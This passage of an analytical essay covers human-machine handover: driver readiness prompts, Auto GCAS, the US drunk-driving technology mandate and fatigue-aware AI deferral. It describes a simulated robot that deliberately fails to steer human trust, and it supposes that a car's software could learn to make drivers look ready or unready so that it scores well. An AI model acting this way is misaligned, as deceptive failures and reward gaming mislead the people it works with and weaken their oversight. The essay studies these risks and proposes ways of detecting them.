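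Other experiments suggest that drivers who feel more awake don't necessarily react faster. In *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), 180 students drove a simulator with different levels of automation, and some played a trivia game or talked on the phone. Both activities made people feel less tired, but neither made them brake faster when a slow vehicle pulled out after they had resumed manual control. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which a quiz during automated driving led to faster braking but didn't change how sleepy people felt. In another, texting or talking while the car drove kept drivers' reactions from slowing as they usually do.

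Timing may explain some of the disagreement. In *The Relationship Between Cell Phone Use And Management Of Driver Fatigue*, Saxby, Matthews and Neubauer (2017) started the conversation just after drivers had taken over. The conversation didn't speed up their emergency braking, and it made tired drivers less aware of how badly they were doing. This is worrying for a car that relies on what drivers say about their own state, because talking to them could make their answers less reliable.

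Conversation may also fail with the drivers who need it most. Xiaolu Bai, who tested spoken prompts in partly automated cars, says in AlphaGalileo's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* that the prompts are "insufficient to improve driver performance" when people are absorbed in a demanding task. Most of Cockram's drivers had nothing else to do when Zoe spoke, unlike the driver with the film in Feng's example.

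Conversation can keep drivers awake for a while and may help them get into position sooner. Researchers do not yet know whether it makes them drive better in the first minute after a takeover.

### A robot that models trust

A car could manipulate the driver as well as misread them. Manipulation here means changing a person's state or signals in a way that serves the system's objective and bypasses the person's judgment. An alarm that wakes a driver before a junction changes their state, but it isn't manipulation, because the driver knows what it is for and can decide how to respond.

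In the clearest worked example, which comes from robotics, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) programmed a robot arm to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table (*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*). Each time the arm reached for an object, a person could let it continue or move the object themselves. The person and robot, scored as a team, gained 3 points if the robot moved the glass safely and lost 9 if the robot dropped it. They gained 1 point for each bottle the robot moved safely, with no penalty for a dropped bottle. The score didn't change when the person moved an object.

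The robot can't observe trust directly. It assigns a probability to each trust level from 1 to 7 and updates these probabilities as it sees whether the person steps in and how each attempt turns out. Then it plans ahead, taking into account how its next action will change the person's trust. The model of the person came from 222 people online, whose trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. In that model, more trust means a stronger belief, b, that the robot will succeed, and the probability that the person lets it continue is:

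P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for failure)

Someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass has x = 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 9 = −3, and lets it continue only about 5% of the time. Someone who puts the chance at 90% has x = 1.8 and lets it continue 86% of the time. With a bottle, even someone who puts the chance at 50% lets it continue 62% of the time. The robot therefore does better to start with the bottles and leave the glass until the person trusts it more.

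Chen and colleagues tested this on 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with the real arm. They compared the trust-aware robot with a version that ignored trust and went for the glass first. With the trust-aware robot, people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory, and teams scored significantly higher.

The robot influenced trust only by changing the order of its tasks. It succeeded every time, so anyone who stepped in was mistaken. This is hard to call manipulation, because people saw real evidence of the robot's ability when it handled the bottles and could judge it for themselves. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots, so the benefit seems to have come from when people trusted the robot rather than how much they trusted it overall. But if the robot had been good with bottles and bad with glasses,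 the same order would have built up people's trust just before trusting it became dangerous.

The phrase "sometimes fails intentionally" in the paper's abstract refers to the robot's simulated behaviour, which people never saw. Chen and colleagues used the learned model to work out what the robot would do if it had a 90% chance of dropping the glass and could also fail on purpose. In the resulting plan, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person doesn't step in, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will take over when it reaches for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

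The deliberate failures fit the definition of manipulation, even though they protect the glass and the person may be glad of the result. They work because the person takes them for real mistakes. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, and justify the tactic by pointing out that their robot arm can't speak. That justification doesn't apply to a talking car, which can tell the driver that it handles roadworks badly.

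Later work moved closer to driving. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) models a person who supervises a robot and may take over when their trust is low. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) offers a more honest approach, in which the person and the robot each form a more accurate picture of what the other wants and can do. This improved the team's performance and the person's trust.

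### What a car could learn from its reward

Suppose a car's software gets a higher score when the driver passes the attention check and takes the wheel quickly and smoothly. If the software tries different wordings and timings and keeps the ones that score well, it could over time become very good at getting drivers to look ready, whether or not they are. "Look at the road and tell me when you're ready" would probably score well because it asks for the signs the check measures. A tone that makes it awkward to say no might also score well. Explaining the roadworks takes longer, and the software would learn to do it only if the driver's better understanding raised the score.

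If the score depends instead on how much of the journey the car drives itself, each handback lowers it. The software might then learn to ask questions at the most exciting point of the film, or to ask ones that are hard to answer quickly. The driver's slow replies and averted eyes would count as evidence that the driver isn't ready, and the car would keep control. Neither kind of car needs to intend to deceive, since the software only repeats what has scored well.

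A score based on trust could go wrong in a similar way. In the simulator experiment by Wang and colleagues, showing drivers what the car had detected improved their awareness of the situation most, while showing them where it planned to go increased their trust most. A designer who wanted drivers to trust the car would therefore choose a different display than a designer who wanted them to notice its mistakes.

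None of these researchers observed a car learning to make drivers look ready or unready. Mahajan's assistant influenced where people looked, but a person triggered its recorded messages and no software learned from the results. Chen's robot chose its actions partly for their effect on trust, and people watched it do so, but it failed deliberately only in simulation. We can only infer that a car would learn either habit from how its reward would work. The inference is plausible because either habit would require only a system that can vary its prompts and a score based on signs of readiness instead of readiness itself.

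### How to catch it

Feng proposes several ways to check whether prompts actually prepare drivers, which would also help expose manipulation. Researchers should test readiness models on new drivers and on types of interaction absent from the training data. For example, they could train a model in cars that use three styles of prompt, then test it with a fourth. If the model starts to classify unready drivers as ready, it probably learned how people respond to the original three styles. A car that keeps adjusting its prompts after it goes on sale would need new tests as it changes, and Feng wants records that link any decline in drivers' readiness to a specific software version.

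Researchers also need to measure the driver's understanding independently of the signs the car uses. In a simulator, they can pause the drive and ask which lane is closed, then see how the person drives. The results of this check have to stay out of the car's reward. Otherwise the software could learn to say "the left lane is closed" just before the researchers ask, and the driver would pass without having looked.

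The car should also record when it stays silent and the rule that led it to do so. Suppose 95% of handbacks go well after a prompt and 80% go well without one. The prompts may be helping, or the car may speak mainly on quiet, straight roads, where most handbacks go well anyway. With these records, researchers can compare prompted and unprompted handbacks in similar situations. In a simulator, they can also randomize whether the car speaks. The records could also reveal a car that goes quiet whenever its driver is watching the road and could easily take over.

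These checks find a problem only after it has affected many drivers, but each driver needs protection sooner. If the car has made a driver look unready, they can still take over by using the off switch under Regulation 157, or by holding the wheel and braking. Drivers have less protection when the car has made them look ready when they aren't, because they are already driving by the time the mistake becomes apparent.

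## Machines that take or refuse control for safety's sake

Taking control from a person, or refusing to let them start, needs a stronger justification than delaying a handback, when the machine already has control. Since 2014, some US fighter jets have taken control when their pilots were about to fly into the ground. A 2021 US law requires future cars to stop or restrict drunk drivers, but the regulator has yet to write the rule. The cars would have to assess the driver's condition, whereas the jets only have to predict the aircraft's path.

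### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to these accidents, called controlled flight into terrain. Hard manoeuvres can make a pilot pass out or lose track of which way is up. *Auto GCAS*, from F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, adds that pilots can fixate on a target or have too much to do.

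The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that steers an aircraft away from the ground. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that the software predicts crashes by comparing the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up.

The system waits until a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted. How long it can wait depends on the geometry of the dive. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second that can pull up at 5 g would lose about 300 metres of height in the pull-up, plus about 140 metres if it first needed a second to roll upright. The software can therefore leave the pilot in control until the jet is about 440 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. In a 20-degree dive at the same speed,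 the height is only about 130 metres.

This calculation uses no information about the pilot. An unconscious pilot, a disoriented one and one staring at a target all get the same recovery if their aircraft are on the same path. Because the system doesn't estimate the pilot's readiness, it can't get that wrong, though it can still be wrong about the terrain or the aircraft's position.

According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, the most important requirement for a ground collision avoidance system is "Do No Harm", meaning that it must not make flying less safe. This requirement comes before preventing crashes. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for much of the US fighter fleet, says the system should activate only when it has to, and then prevent the collision. A designer who follows this order will accept failing to prevent a few crashes to avoid pulling up a jet whose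 pilot is deliberately flying low. The pilot can also override a recovery with a switch on the control stick.

Once the jet is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again, and the software doesn't check whether the pilot is awake. If the pilot is still unconscious and the jet starts to sink, the same calculation can trigger another recovery. In the earlier formula, Auto GCAS lowers u, the loss from handing control to someone who isn't ready, without raising p, the probability that the person is ready. With r = 1 and k = 10, cutting u from 100 to 20 lowers the threshold for a handback from 0.91 to 0.53. Regulation 157's requirement that emergency braking stay on after a takeover works the same way.

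### The record of saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither count is dated, so the higher one may include one later save. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

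Popular Science described two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. In one case, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) engaged at about 2,600 feet. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee from an allied country who also passed out and later met the engineers who had tested the software.

Counting saves takes judgment, because a disoriented pilot might have recovered in time without the system, though an unconscious one probably wouldn't have. These totals also leave out how often the system pulled up unnecessarily. The laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes is a design expectation, which a dozen or so saves can't confirm. Still, the evidence is much better than for any readiness model, because the saves happened in ordinary flying and not in a simulator. The Air Force is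 still developing the system, and Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) mentions an expansion and upgrade under way in April 2026.

Auto GCAS would probably not have saved Air France 447, because it responds by pulling up, and a stalled aircraft needs its nose lowered. Even so, engineers see no reason why airliners couldn't carry similar technology, according to a safety assessment hosted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The assessment also warns that pilots are adamant about keeping final authority.

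### A law against letting drunk people drive

In 2019 a drunk driver going the wrong way on a Kentucky motorway killed the Abbas family as they returned to Michigan from a holiday. Debbie Dingell, a member of Congress from Michigan, then pushed for the provision that became section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, as Burke reported for The Detroit News. The section directs the government to require "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger cars.

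NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the US road safety regulator, reproduces the definition. A car can comply in either of two ways, or combine them:

- It can "passively monitor the performance of a driver" to identify accurately whether the driver "may be impaired", and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" if it detects impairment.
- It can passively and accurately detect whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, and prevent or limit driving if it is over.

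NHTSA takes "passively" to mean that the driver doesn't have to do anything. That rules out requiring every driver to blow into a tube, as people convicted of drunk driving already do in cars fitted with ignition interlocks.

The first option is a readiness estimate. It is broad because its wording doesn't mention alcohol. In a January 2024 notice asking for public comments, NHTSA also counted drowsiness and distraction as impairment, and described telling these states apart as one of the unsolved problems. The second option is narrower and easier to check because blood alcohol is a physical quantity with a legal limit.

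### The missed deadline

The final rule was due by 15 November 2024. A month later, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) gave Congress the agency's reasons for not issuing the rule, and the 2026 report stated that its findings had not changed materially. The law allows an extension of up to three years, which would move the deadline to 15 November 2027 at the latest, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*.

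NHTSA's main reason is that the technology isn't ready. Two reviews it published in 2024 found no product on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Since 2008 the agency has worked with a carmakers' coalition on breath and touch sensors, but no production car has one that can passively measure alcohol at the legal limit. Cameras are more common, but most monitor drivers for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness.

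A federal safety standard also needs an objective test, so that a manufacturer can know beforehand whether a car will pass. For such a test, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. Testing a camera would be harder, because the test would have to reproduce how drunk people look and move.

The agency is also unsure what a moving car should do. Preventing a parked car from moving is probably effective, but stopping in a traffic lane could have "significant unintended consequences". Cars under Regulation 157 face the same danger when nobody responds to a request to take over.

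### Congress and the "kill switch"

Opponents call the technology a kill switch, and some politicians have claimed that the government could use it to shut off anyone's car. Kelley Blue Book's *Explaining the Car ‘Kill Switch’ Controversy* points out that the law lets a car disable itself but gives nobody outside the car control over it. Some privacy advocates worry that remote control could come later, because modern cars already communicate with their makers' servers. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which campaigned for the law, rejects any technology that gives the police or government access.

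In January 2026 Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, tried to bar spending on the mandate. The House rejected his amendment by 268 votes to 164 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026), with 57 Republicans voting against it (NOLN, *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails*, 2026). In April Roy proposed a full repeal (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026). In July McGreevy reported that Scott Perry, another Republican, was promoting a repeal bill, citing privacy and cost (*Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, 2026).

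Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* raises a more practical objection, that simple, cheap measures often work better than unproven technology. The law was still in force in late October 2026, when *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a critical column by Fix (2026), noted that NHTSA had not even formally proposed a rule.

### How many sober drivers would a car refuse?

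Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warned Congress that even 99.9% accuracy could still mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. The agency's own trip count would put the number higher, at about 227 million (0.1% of 227 billion).

Most of those errors would be wrong refusals, because the driver is sober on nearly all trips. The agency cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, that is about one trip in 1,800. The table assumes that every car has the technology, that it checks once per trip and that it is equally accurate for sober and impaired drivers.

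| Accuracy | Sober drivers it wrongly refuses per day | Impaired drivers it stops per day | Impaired drivers it misses per day | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.2 million | 344,000 | 3,500 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 622,000 | 348,000 | 350 | 64% |
| 99.99% | 62,000 | 348,000 | 35 | 15% |

At 99.9% accuracy, a system would wrongly refuse someone who drives three times a day about once a year, unless its errors fell repeatedly on the same people, as those of readiness models do.

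The assumption of equal accuracy probably understates how accurate alcohol sensors are. NHTSA's complaint is about errors near the legal limit, but most drivers have drunk no alcohol, so a breath sensor should rarely confuse them with drunk people. The assumption is more realistic for cameras, which could mistake tiredness or illness for drunkenness.

Whether 622,000 wrong refusals a day is too many depends on how long each one delays a sober driver. Drunk-driving crashes killed 11,904 people in 2024, according to Consumer Reports. NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a cause in 94% of crashes involving a driver over the limit, so a perfect system might prevent about 11,200 deaths a year. At 99.9% accuracy, there would be about 20,000 wrong refusals for each life saved. Ten-minute delays would add up to about 139 days per life saved, which is little time compared with a life. Delays of a whole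 day would add up to about 55 years, or roughly a lifetime.

The average also doesn't show the worst cases, such as a parent driving a sick child to hospital or someone escaping a wildfire. A rule could handle some of these cases by limiting the car's speed instead of stopping it, since the law's wording is "prevent or limit". NHTSA hasn't finally decided what accuracy it would require, and it can't choose a sensible figure without first deciding how a refusal affects the driver.

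### Whose good, and whose choice?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Philosophers distinguish a soft kind, which interferes only when the choice isn't really the person's own because they are confused, misinformed or impaired, from a hard kind, which overrides competent choices as well. Interfering to protect other people isn't paternalism at all. These distinctions separate cases that people often lump together:

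| | To protect the person | To protect other people |
|---|---|---|
| The person is competent | A jet stops an alert pilot from flying low over empty desert | A car cancels an alert driver's swerve into an occupied lane |
| The person is impaired | A jet recovers itself after its pilot passes out | A car refuses to start for a drunk driver |

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill, who rejected hard paternalism, discussed a case much like the unconscious pilot's. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, an official may seize them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the official should give a warning and leave the choice to the person, unless the person is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think clearly.

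Auto GCAS meets these conditions unusually well. It acts when a crash is seconds away, too late for a warning to help much, and pilots who fixate on a target are "absorbed" in Mill's sense. It also protects a choice the pilot has already made, since practically nobody who flies low intends to hit the ground. Its designers can assume this without knowing anything about the particular pilot.

The main reason to stop a drunk driver is to protect others, as the Abbas family's deaths show, although many of the people who die are the drunk drivers themselves. Impaired judgment and danger to others together make a strong case for refusing to let the person drive, so "paternalism" is the wrong complaint against the law's aim. But that case depends on the driver actually being drunk. If the car mistakes a sober driver for a drunk one, it overrides a competent choice and protects nobody.

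Mill also thought it legitimate to put special restrictions on people convicted of drunken violence. Ignition interlocks for convicted drivers fit that idea, because the driver's conduct justifies the restriction. The 2021 law would instead require a check of every driver on every trip. The usual defence, that a passive check places no burden on a sober driver, holds only as long as the check is accurate.

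### When a machine may take authority without asking

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012), the engineers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan dispute the common principle that the human must always have final authority over the automation. They argue that who should have final authority depends on the situation, and that a machine may sometimes need to take authority without the person's consent. They use probability theory and consider two kinds of mistake by a driver.

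In one, the driver fails to do something necessary. The car ahead brakes hard and the driver, who is distracted, doesn't react. The computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. If its errors about the road and about the driver are independent, the chances of preventing the accident are:

with a warning: P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds)

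with automatic braking: P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver isn't braking)

Suppose the first two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, and 70% of drivers respond to the warning in time. A warning then prevents about 66% of the accidents, and automatic braking prevents about 94%.

In the other kind of mistake, the driver starts to do something dangerous, such as changing lanes in front of a faster car. Inagaki and Sheridan compare a warning with two kinds of intervention. Soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, but a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while. The calculation is similar. In the table, the computer is assumed to detect 90% of intended lane changes and 95% of dangerous traffic, and to mistake safe traffic for dangerous 2% of the time. Drivers are assumed to give up the lane change 60% of the time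 after a warning and 80% of the time when the wheel stiffens.

| | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents it prevents per 1,000 dangerous lane changes | 513 | 684 | 855 |
| Mistaken interventions per 1,000 safe lane changes | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| What the driver can do about a mistaken one | Ignore it | Push harder | Nothing |

Hard protection always prevents the most accidents in this model, because the other figures are multiplied by an extra probability of at most 1. It may still not be the best choice overall. If one lane change in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 lane changes hard protection prevents fewer than two more accidents than soft protection, and it blocks 180 safe lane changes. A blocked driver usually waits only a few seconds, but blocking an evasive swerve could cause a crash, as it could under Regulation 157.

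Inagaki and Sheridan recognise these drawbacks but don't quantify them. They also note that mistaken interventions are harder to avoid in the lane-change case. The computer has to infer what a driver intends, for instance from frequent glances at the side mirror, whereas it can easily sense whether a driver is pressing the brake.

In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to act, but were more reluctant to let the car block a lane change, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so fear of errors alone is unlikely to explain the reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing what they failed to do but dislike it stopping them from doing what they want. They recommend letting the person take authority back when needed,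 as soft protection does.

A car that won't start prevents the driver from doing what they want and gives them no way to override it, whereas Auto GCAS does something the pilot has failed to do and lets the pilot override it. If Inagaki and Sheridan are right, people would resent such a car even if it never made a mistake.

Automatic braking is the easier case, and regulators are still struggling with it. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move the deadline for stronger automatic emergency braking in new US cars from 2029 to 2031. The agency's head said the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

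### The dispute over final authority

One argument for giving machines more authority is that a right to decide is useless to someone who has no time to exercise it. Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether a machine that detects that the driver is late to act should do nothing just because nobody has told it to act. They add that it may be unwise to blame a person for an accident simply because they formally had all the authority, if they had almost no time to act. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances", which Inagaki and Sheridan consider unrealistic. Inagaki had already argued in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011) that safety requires letting the car take authority from the driver.

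Machines that take control for safety's sake can also make mistakes, and a person is often the last chance to correct them. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was wrong, and 346 people died in the crashes. The pilots had switches that could disable the software, but before the first crash Boeing had not told airlines' pilots that it existed. To have final authority, a person therefore needs to know what the machine is doing and have both the means and the time to stop it.

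Pilots' organisations defend the principle for this kind of reason. ALPA's *Enabling New Airspace Features for a More Complex and Growing NAS* (2025), from the largest US pilots' union, supports new technology that keeps the pilot as "the ultimate authority". Responsibility is also part of the argument, since a captain who answers for the safety of a flight can reasonably object to a machine that makes decisions the captain can't reverse.

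If a pilot has passed out, insisting that the pilot must decide means letting the aircraft crash. Auto GCAS starts the recovery without permission but lets a conscious pilot cancel it. This works because the pilots who most need the recovery are the least likely to cancel it. A disoriented pilot might cancel it by mistake, but without the override an alert pilot couldn't correct the machine. UN rules similarly let a driver override an automated car by steering firmly enough. The off-switch game, from AI safety research, is a formal model of when a machine should accept being overruled.

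The same compromise fails for drunk drivers, who would press the override. But a sober driver whom the passive sensor wrongly refuses still needs a way to correct the car. The car could offer a breath test and start if the result was clear. If the passive check is 99.9% accurate, the breath test is 99% accurate and their errors are independent, the breath test would cut wrong refusals from 622,000 a day to about 6,200. It would also let through about 3,500 of the 348,000 impaired drivers whom the passive check had caught. NHTSA would have to decide whether a breath test is compatible with the word "passively".

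## A system that stops sending cases to a tired expert

A handback in a car or an aircraft returns control of the whole vehicle, but in a hospital it more often returns a single decision. The AI system handles most cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert. Researchers call this deferral. A deferral system combines a classifier, which produces an answer for each case, with a rule that determines whether to use that answer or ask the expert.

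The simplest rules for handing cases to a person depend only on the machine's uncertainty, so they send a tired reviewer the same cases as an alert one. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* tested one such rule on eye scans, using software that estimated how likely each patient was to need an injection. If the estimate fell between 20% and 80%, the scan went to a person. The rule sent people 89 of the 412 examinations, including 36 of the 61 that the software got wrong.

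A better rule also considers the expert. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe the version that makes the fewest mistakes, which defers when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on the case. This is the earlier handback calculation with every mistake counted as equally bad. But most such systems estimate the expert's chance of being right from past answers without separating morning from evening, so in effect they treat the expert as equally good all day.

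Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 is typical. Their system, FALCON, accounts for how many cases the expert has already handled.

### A curve and a counter

FALCON's picture of the expert is a fatigue curve with two phases. Accuracy first climbs to a peak as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve towards a floor. If n is the number of cases the expert has handled, the second phase is:

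accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

Here m is the midpoint of the decline and k sets how steep it is. One of the example curves has a peak of 95%, a floor of 50%, a steepness of 0.09 and a midpoint halfway through the session. In a session of 100 cases, an expert who follows this curve is most accurate after two or three cases. Accuracy then falls to about 92% after 20 cases, 82% after 40, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80.

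If the AI is right 70% of the time, the expert is more accurate than the AI for the first 52 cases and less accurate from the 53rd. The curve adds up to about 72 correct answers out of 100 for the expert working alone, compared with 70 for the AI alone. If the expert does the first 52 cases and the AI does the other 48, they get about 79 right.

The counter rises by one for each case the expert handles and doesn't change when the AI handles one. In this model, the choice of which 52 cases the expert handles therefore matters a great deal, while their timing doesn't. Suppose the AI has an 85% chance of getting the current case right and the expert has a 92% chance. The simple rule sends the case to the expert. But each case makes the expert slightly worse at the next, so it may be better to save the expert for a later case where the AI has only a 40% chance.

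To plan ahead like this, Zhang and colleagues use a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices where each choice changes the situation for the next and a running total must stay within limits. At each step, the situation consists of the current case and the expert's count. The system sends the case to either the AI or the expert, and earns one point if the final answer is correct. The running total is the number of cases the expert gets, which has both a lower and an upper limit.

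FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, using a method called PPO-Lagrangian. The PPO part makes choices more likely if they led to more points than expected, and keeps each adjustment small so that training stays stable. The Lagrangian part turns the two limits into penalties:

score = points − a × (excess over the upper limit) − b × (shortfall below the lower limit)

The weights a and b adjust automatically. If the system sends the expert too many cases, a rises until deferring stops being worthwhile, and if it sends too few, b rises instead. With limits of 55% and 65%, the expert handles about 60% of cases. The penalties apply during training, so they make a breach of the limits unlikely but don't prevent one in any particular session.

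### Results with a simulated expert

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four existing deferral methods on four image datasets. Two of those methods learn a single fixed model of the expert. The other two, L2D-Pop and EA-L2D, can adjust to a new expert from a small sample of that expert's answers, but still assume that the expert's accuracy stays constant. Each score below is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the AI's share of the work, so it is roughly the average accuracy over every split from all-human to all-AI.

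| Images | FALCON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| Mouse bone (MiceBone) | 86.1% | 84.6% |

The system's lead is largest when the expert tires. On the everyday objects, it was 4.6 points with an expert who tired normally and 4.2 with one who tired rapidly, without retraining for either pattern. With an expert who stayed above 80% throughout, the lead was 2.5 points, and it fell to 0.8 once all the methods had trained on that kind of expert. Dividing the work with such a steady expert also did no better than leaving it all to one party.

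The test used software to simulate the expert. For each image, the software gave the right answer with the probability set by the curve, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. FALCON's win is unsurprising under these conditions, because it had trained on curves from the same family and, unlike the systems it was compared with, it received the expert's case count.

The paper's section on "real-world human studies" still uses a simulated expert, who labels colon slides. The expert's performance declines along a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON again beat the methods it was compared with, but the answers were simulated and the curve came from people doing a different task.

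### Do experts tire that much?

The best evidence from practice suggests that experts often don't get worse over a long session. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed data from 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. It found no significant fall in the share of cancers detected over as many as 200 consecutive cases. False alarms fell, and the share of women recalled for further tests dropped from 4.7% at the start of a session to 3.2% by the 200th case.

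A finding of "no significant fall" doesn't rule out a small one. In the researchers' model, every five extra cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, the odds fall by about 4%, with an interval from an 11% drop to a 2% rise. The 1997 curve drops by 15% over 100 cases, which is outside that interval, and FALCON's example curve is much steeper than the 1997 one.

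A gate that took work away from these experts late in a session would have done so when they were causing the fewest unnecessary recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became more reluctant to recall women as the session went on, while their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue stayed the same. A curve with a single number for accuracy can't separate a change in reluctance from a change in ability.

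The experts also chose their own breaks, so they may have stopped before fatigue showed. If so, the study supports letting people regulate their own workload, and its findings may not carry over to jobs where a machine sets the pace, such as approving the actions of AI agents. In a similar Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, correct recalls fell by 5% over the first 100 cases and false recalls fell by 19%.

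Other studies do find fatigue among radiologists. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop where 197 radiologists' rate of correctly clearing healthy cases fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They also cite an analysis of 117,402 trainee reports, which found that drafts differed more from the final versions as the day went on. But when Mou and colleagues converted that pattern into a realistic range of accuracy, the changes were too small to alter any decision about whether to defer. They therefore multiplied the swings within each day by three for one group of trainees and by six for the other to make their experiment informative.

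Tracking an expert's fatigue helps only if fatigue can lower their accuracy from above the AI's to below it. An expert whose accuracy drops from 90% to 85% should keep getting cases on which the AI is 70% accurate.

### A person who is still sharp

FALCON estimates readiness from the case count and what it learned in training about how people decline, without measuring fatigue itself. In Le Blanc and Oxstrand's list of triggers, this counts as a model of the operator.

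If the expert in the earlier example in fact stays at 92% all session, the system still switches to the AI after 52 cases. The AI gets 70% of the remaining 48 right, where the expert would have gotten 92%. The system therefore loses between ten and eleven correct answers in every 100 cases and never detects the loss. This false unready verdict repeats every day, and the expert can't correct it because the model has no step in which a person asks for a case back.

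The counter also never goes down within a session, even after an hour's lunch break. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left recovery out to isolate the effect of the system's choices, and they reset the count between sessions to represent a night's sleep. But *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection* found that radiologists were least accurate in the early morning, when they had the most to read, and a counter that starts each day at zero would rate them near their best then. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, correction rates held steady late in night shifts at a hospital that caps shifts at 12 hours and requires rest before and after them. The night shifts were also quieter, so rest may not fully explain the steady rates.

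The obvious fix is to check the expert's recent answers, and Mou and colleagues built a system that does this. They based its simulated experts on three people from a group of 2,571 who had labelled everyday images online. Only 18 of the 2,571 had become more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session. One of the three dropped suddenly to about 15% accuracy around the 100th to 120th image, then recovered completely. A curve that only declines would not show either the sudden drop or the recovery.

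The new system beat ordinary deferral by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points for the three experts. Most of the gain came from learning each person's usual pattern over time. When the researchers withheld all feedback about the expert's recent answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback became more useful when the simulated person departed from their pattern, but it still added at most about 0.6 points.

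The system can check the expert only on cases it sends them, so once it stops sending cases, it cannot detect that the person has recovered. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also limits feedback to deferred cases in its model of experts with limited time. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending the expert a case to check whether they have recovered. Ten such cases would be fairly informative, since an expert with 92% accuracy gets about nine right and one with 60% accuracy gets about six. But somebody has to establish the correct answers quickly, and a cancer missed in breast screening may take years to come to light.

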